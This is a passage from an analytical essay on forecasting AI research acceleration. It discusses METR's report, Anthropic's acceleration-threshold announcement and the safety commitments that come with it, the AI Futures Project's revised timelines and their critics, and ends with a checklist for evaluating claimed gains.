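In the example, the method has a 50% chance of bringing no progress and a 50% chance of bringing 4.8 months of progress at the tenfold rate. The average is 2.4 months, but neither outcome is 2.4 months. (A fuller version would replace the 4.8 months with a range of sizes.) A forecaster should report both possibilities, because people with different plans need different parts of the distribution.

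Suppose the gain comes on top of the trend and a safety team's new safeguards will be ready three months before it expects to need them. That expected date is an average, and there is an even chance that the models will arrive nearly two months before the safeguards.

The team should prepare when the probability that the claim is real, multiplied by the harm that preparing would prevent, exceeds the cost of preparing. If speeding up the work costs $2 million and being caught unprepared would cost $30 million, preparing is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 15, or about 7%. The team should have started before the replication, when the claim had a 20% chance of being real. It could reasonably stop after a failed replication, which would leave a 6% chance. If preparing would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold rises to 2 in 15, or about 13%.

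The writer Zvi Mowshowitz applied similar reasoning to the timelines that people revised after METR's November report. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He still thinks any plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when the crucial events come later.

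### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy for AI-driven acceleration. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In a document dated the previous day, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this, as Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research.

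The policy defines a doubling of progress as two years' worth in one year. Anthropic has to compare its pace with both what it would have expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has ever made without such help. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes or expects such a doubling.

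Expectations are worth including because the research behind a model is finished by the time its benchmark scores are available, so a company that waits for the scores will always be late. Anthropic warned investors in October that it might not notice an acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it said this had already happened.

Waiting for agreement would have taken even longer. METR suspected that the July models might already have crossed the threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who read the later assessment and concluded that Anthropic did appear to have crossed the threshold.

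Zinner's main criticism is that outsiders can't examine the basis for the announcement. Anthropic kept some material out of METR's report, including forecasts for future models. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, so nobody can later judge whether the expectation was right. A statement such as "a 70% chance of a doubling by June 2027" (an invented example) would have let outsiders score the forecast while revealing little to competitors.

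The announcement gives a forecaster little evidence beyond METR's findings, because both depend on Anthropic's internal data. It also reflects a decision to act, which a cautious company might reasonably make at a probability well below 90%, so it would be a mistake to read it as near-certainty.

The required actions are also fairly modest. Anthropic plans to record critical AI-development work, use AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems, and carry out systematic alignment assessments. It won't commit to following its more demanding industry-wide recommendations alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, criticised the first version of the filing for playing down the danger, and observed that Anthropic would not slow down unless its rivals did too. If meeting the threshold required an expensive pause, it would make sense to demand stronger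 evidence first, but an expectation is enough to justify better records and more testing.

### The AI Futures Project's revision

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its forecasts on the same day. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported timelines only slightly shorter than before. Less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. A company with such an AI would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

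METR's report was the biggest reason. Lifland and colleagues inferred from it that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. In even the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4%.

To raise the probability from 4% to even odds, METR's report would have to be 24 times as likely in a world with the 1.7-fold speed-up as in one without it. If it were only five times as likely, the probability would rise to 17%. METR called its guess about AI's share of the acceleration very uncertain, so a ratio of 24 seems hard to justify. But the 4% prior is also doubtful, because such a surprising result may mean that the model was wrong all along, and Lifland and colleagues did look for mistakes in it.

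The forecasters made one of their new forecasts by keeping only the model runs that reached a speed-up of 1.7 by November. The median date for the superhuman researcher in those runs was February 2027. This method treats an uncertain estimate as a known fact, and it relies on the unusual runs of a model that had just done badly. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates moved later.

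Their simpler methods gave dates between 2027 and mid-2028:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the gain in software research per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

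The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because these methods rely heavily on evidence from Anthropic, much of it the same data that METR used. If Anthropic's staff overestimate how much AI helps them, the dates in more than one row are too early. The dates could also be too late, because several of the methods leave out any further speed-up from automation.

The group's record offers a check that it didn't derive from METR's report. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace their scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But by their reading of METR's report, AI's contribution to research, which is the hardest quantity to measure, was five months ahead of the scenario, while most of the other quantities were behind it. That is a reason to put less weight on the 1.7, though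 progress may also have picked up since July.

Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings but later became one of the revision's main critics. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that evidence about automating AI research doesn't show whether the resulting AI would soon master everything else. People with long timelines often expect a shortage of data from other fields to hold that AI back, and METR's report has no evidence on that. This objection counts strongly against the 35% to 65% forecast but doesn't affect the forecast of a superhuman researcher.

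Tadepalli's other arguments concern the cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in the compute that researchers use for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. That speedup is roughly a quarter of the acceleration METR found, so it would weaken but not eliminate the case for a 1.7-fold effect from AI.

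Tadepalli also doubts the staff reports. If AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the latest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of their colleagues or 30% of their team's compute. Tadepalli calculates that these answers imply researchers work only about 1.3 times as fast, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%.

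This figure is probably too low for this purpose. It compares against GPT-5.2 rather than no AI, so it leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. OpenAI's researchers may also benefit less than Anthropic's. Tadepalli, too, expects the true effect to be somewhat higher. Still, asking people what they would give up for a tool seems a better way to value it than asking them for a multiple.

A reasonable forecaster would have shortened timelines after METR's report, but by less than Lifland and colleagues did, because each step from faster benchmark scores to superintelligence in 2027 needs its own discount.

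### A checklist

A prediction is most useful when the forecaster specifies in advance what evidence would change it. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR (2025) asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that, before 2029, two years would bring as much progress as the six years from 2018 to 2024. Progress meant growth in effective compute, which combines training compute with better algorithms. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

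METR then asked what they would think if AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, a likelihood ratio of about 2.5, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5%. Neither group thought they would learn much from AI beating people on a set of day-long research tasks, since many already expected it. The sample was tiny, but the method is easy to copy. Writing down the likelihood ratio before seeing a result makes it harder to exaggerate the result's importance afterwards.

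The predictions worth recording here are about capabilities. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that AI forecasters have done much better on these than on politics.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Signs of failure | Prediction to record in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the gain real? | Code, raw results, and a replication by people with no stake in it | Outsiders can't run the method, or the replication reuses the original data | The chance that a careful replication finds any gain, and the chance that it would do so by mistake |
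| How much survives a fair comparison? | The best older method with the same inputs, tools, tuning and compute | Default settings for the baseline, or an unusually low starting score | The size of the gain after tuning, with a range |
| Does it hold at scale? | Finished training runs at three or more model sizes | The gain shrinks as models grow, or only small models appear | The gain at the next size up |
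| Does it carry over to the tasks that matter? | Scores for each task, new questions, and success rates in real use | One task supplies most of the lead, or scores drop on new questions | The score on a test that doesn't exist yet |
| Does it add to the trend? | Dates, compute and scores for earlier models | The result lies on the old line, or extra compute explains the jump | The best model's score in 6 and 12 months, with and without a trend break |
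| Is it time to act? | The cost of preparing, the harm it would prevent, and the time it takes | The plan works only if the advance comes early, or only if it comes late | The probability at which work will start |
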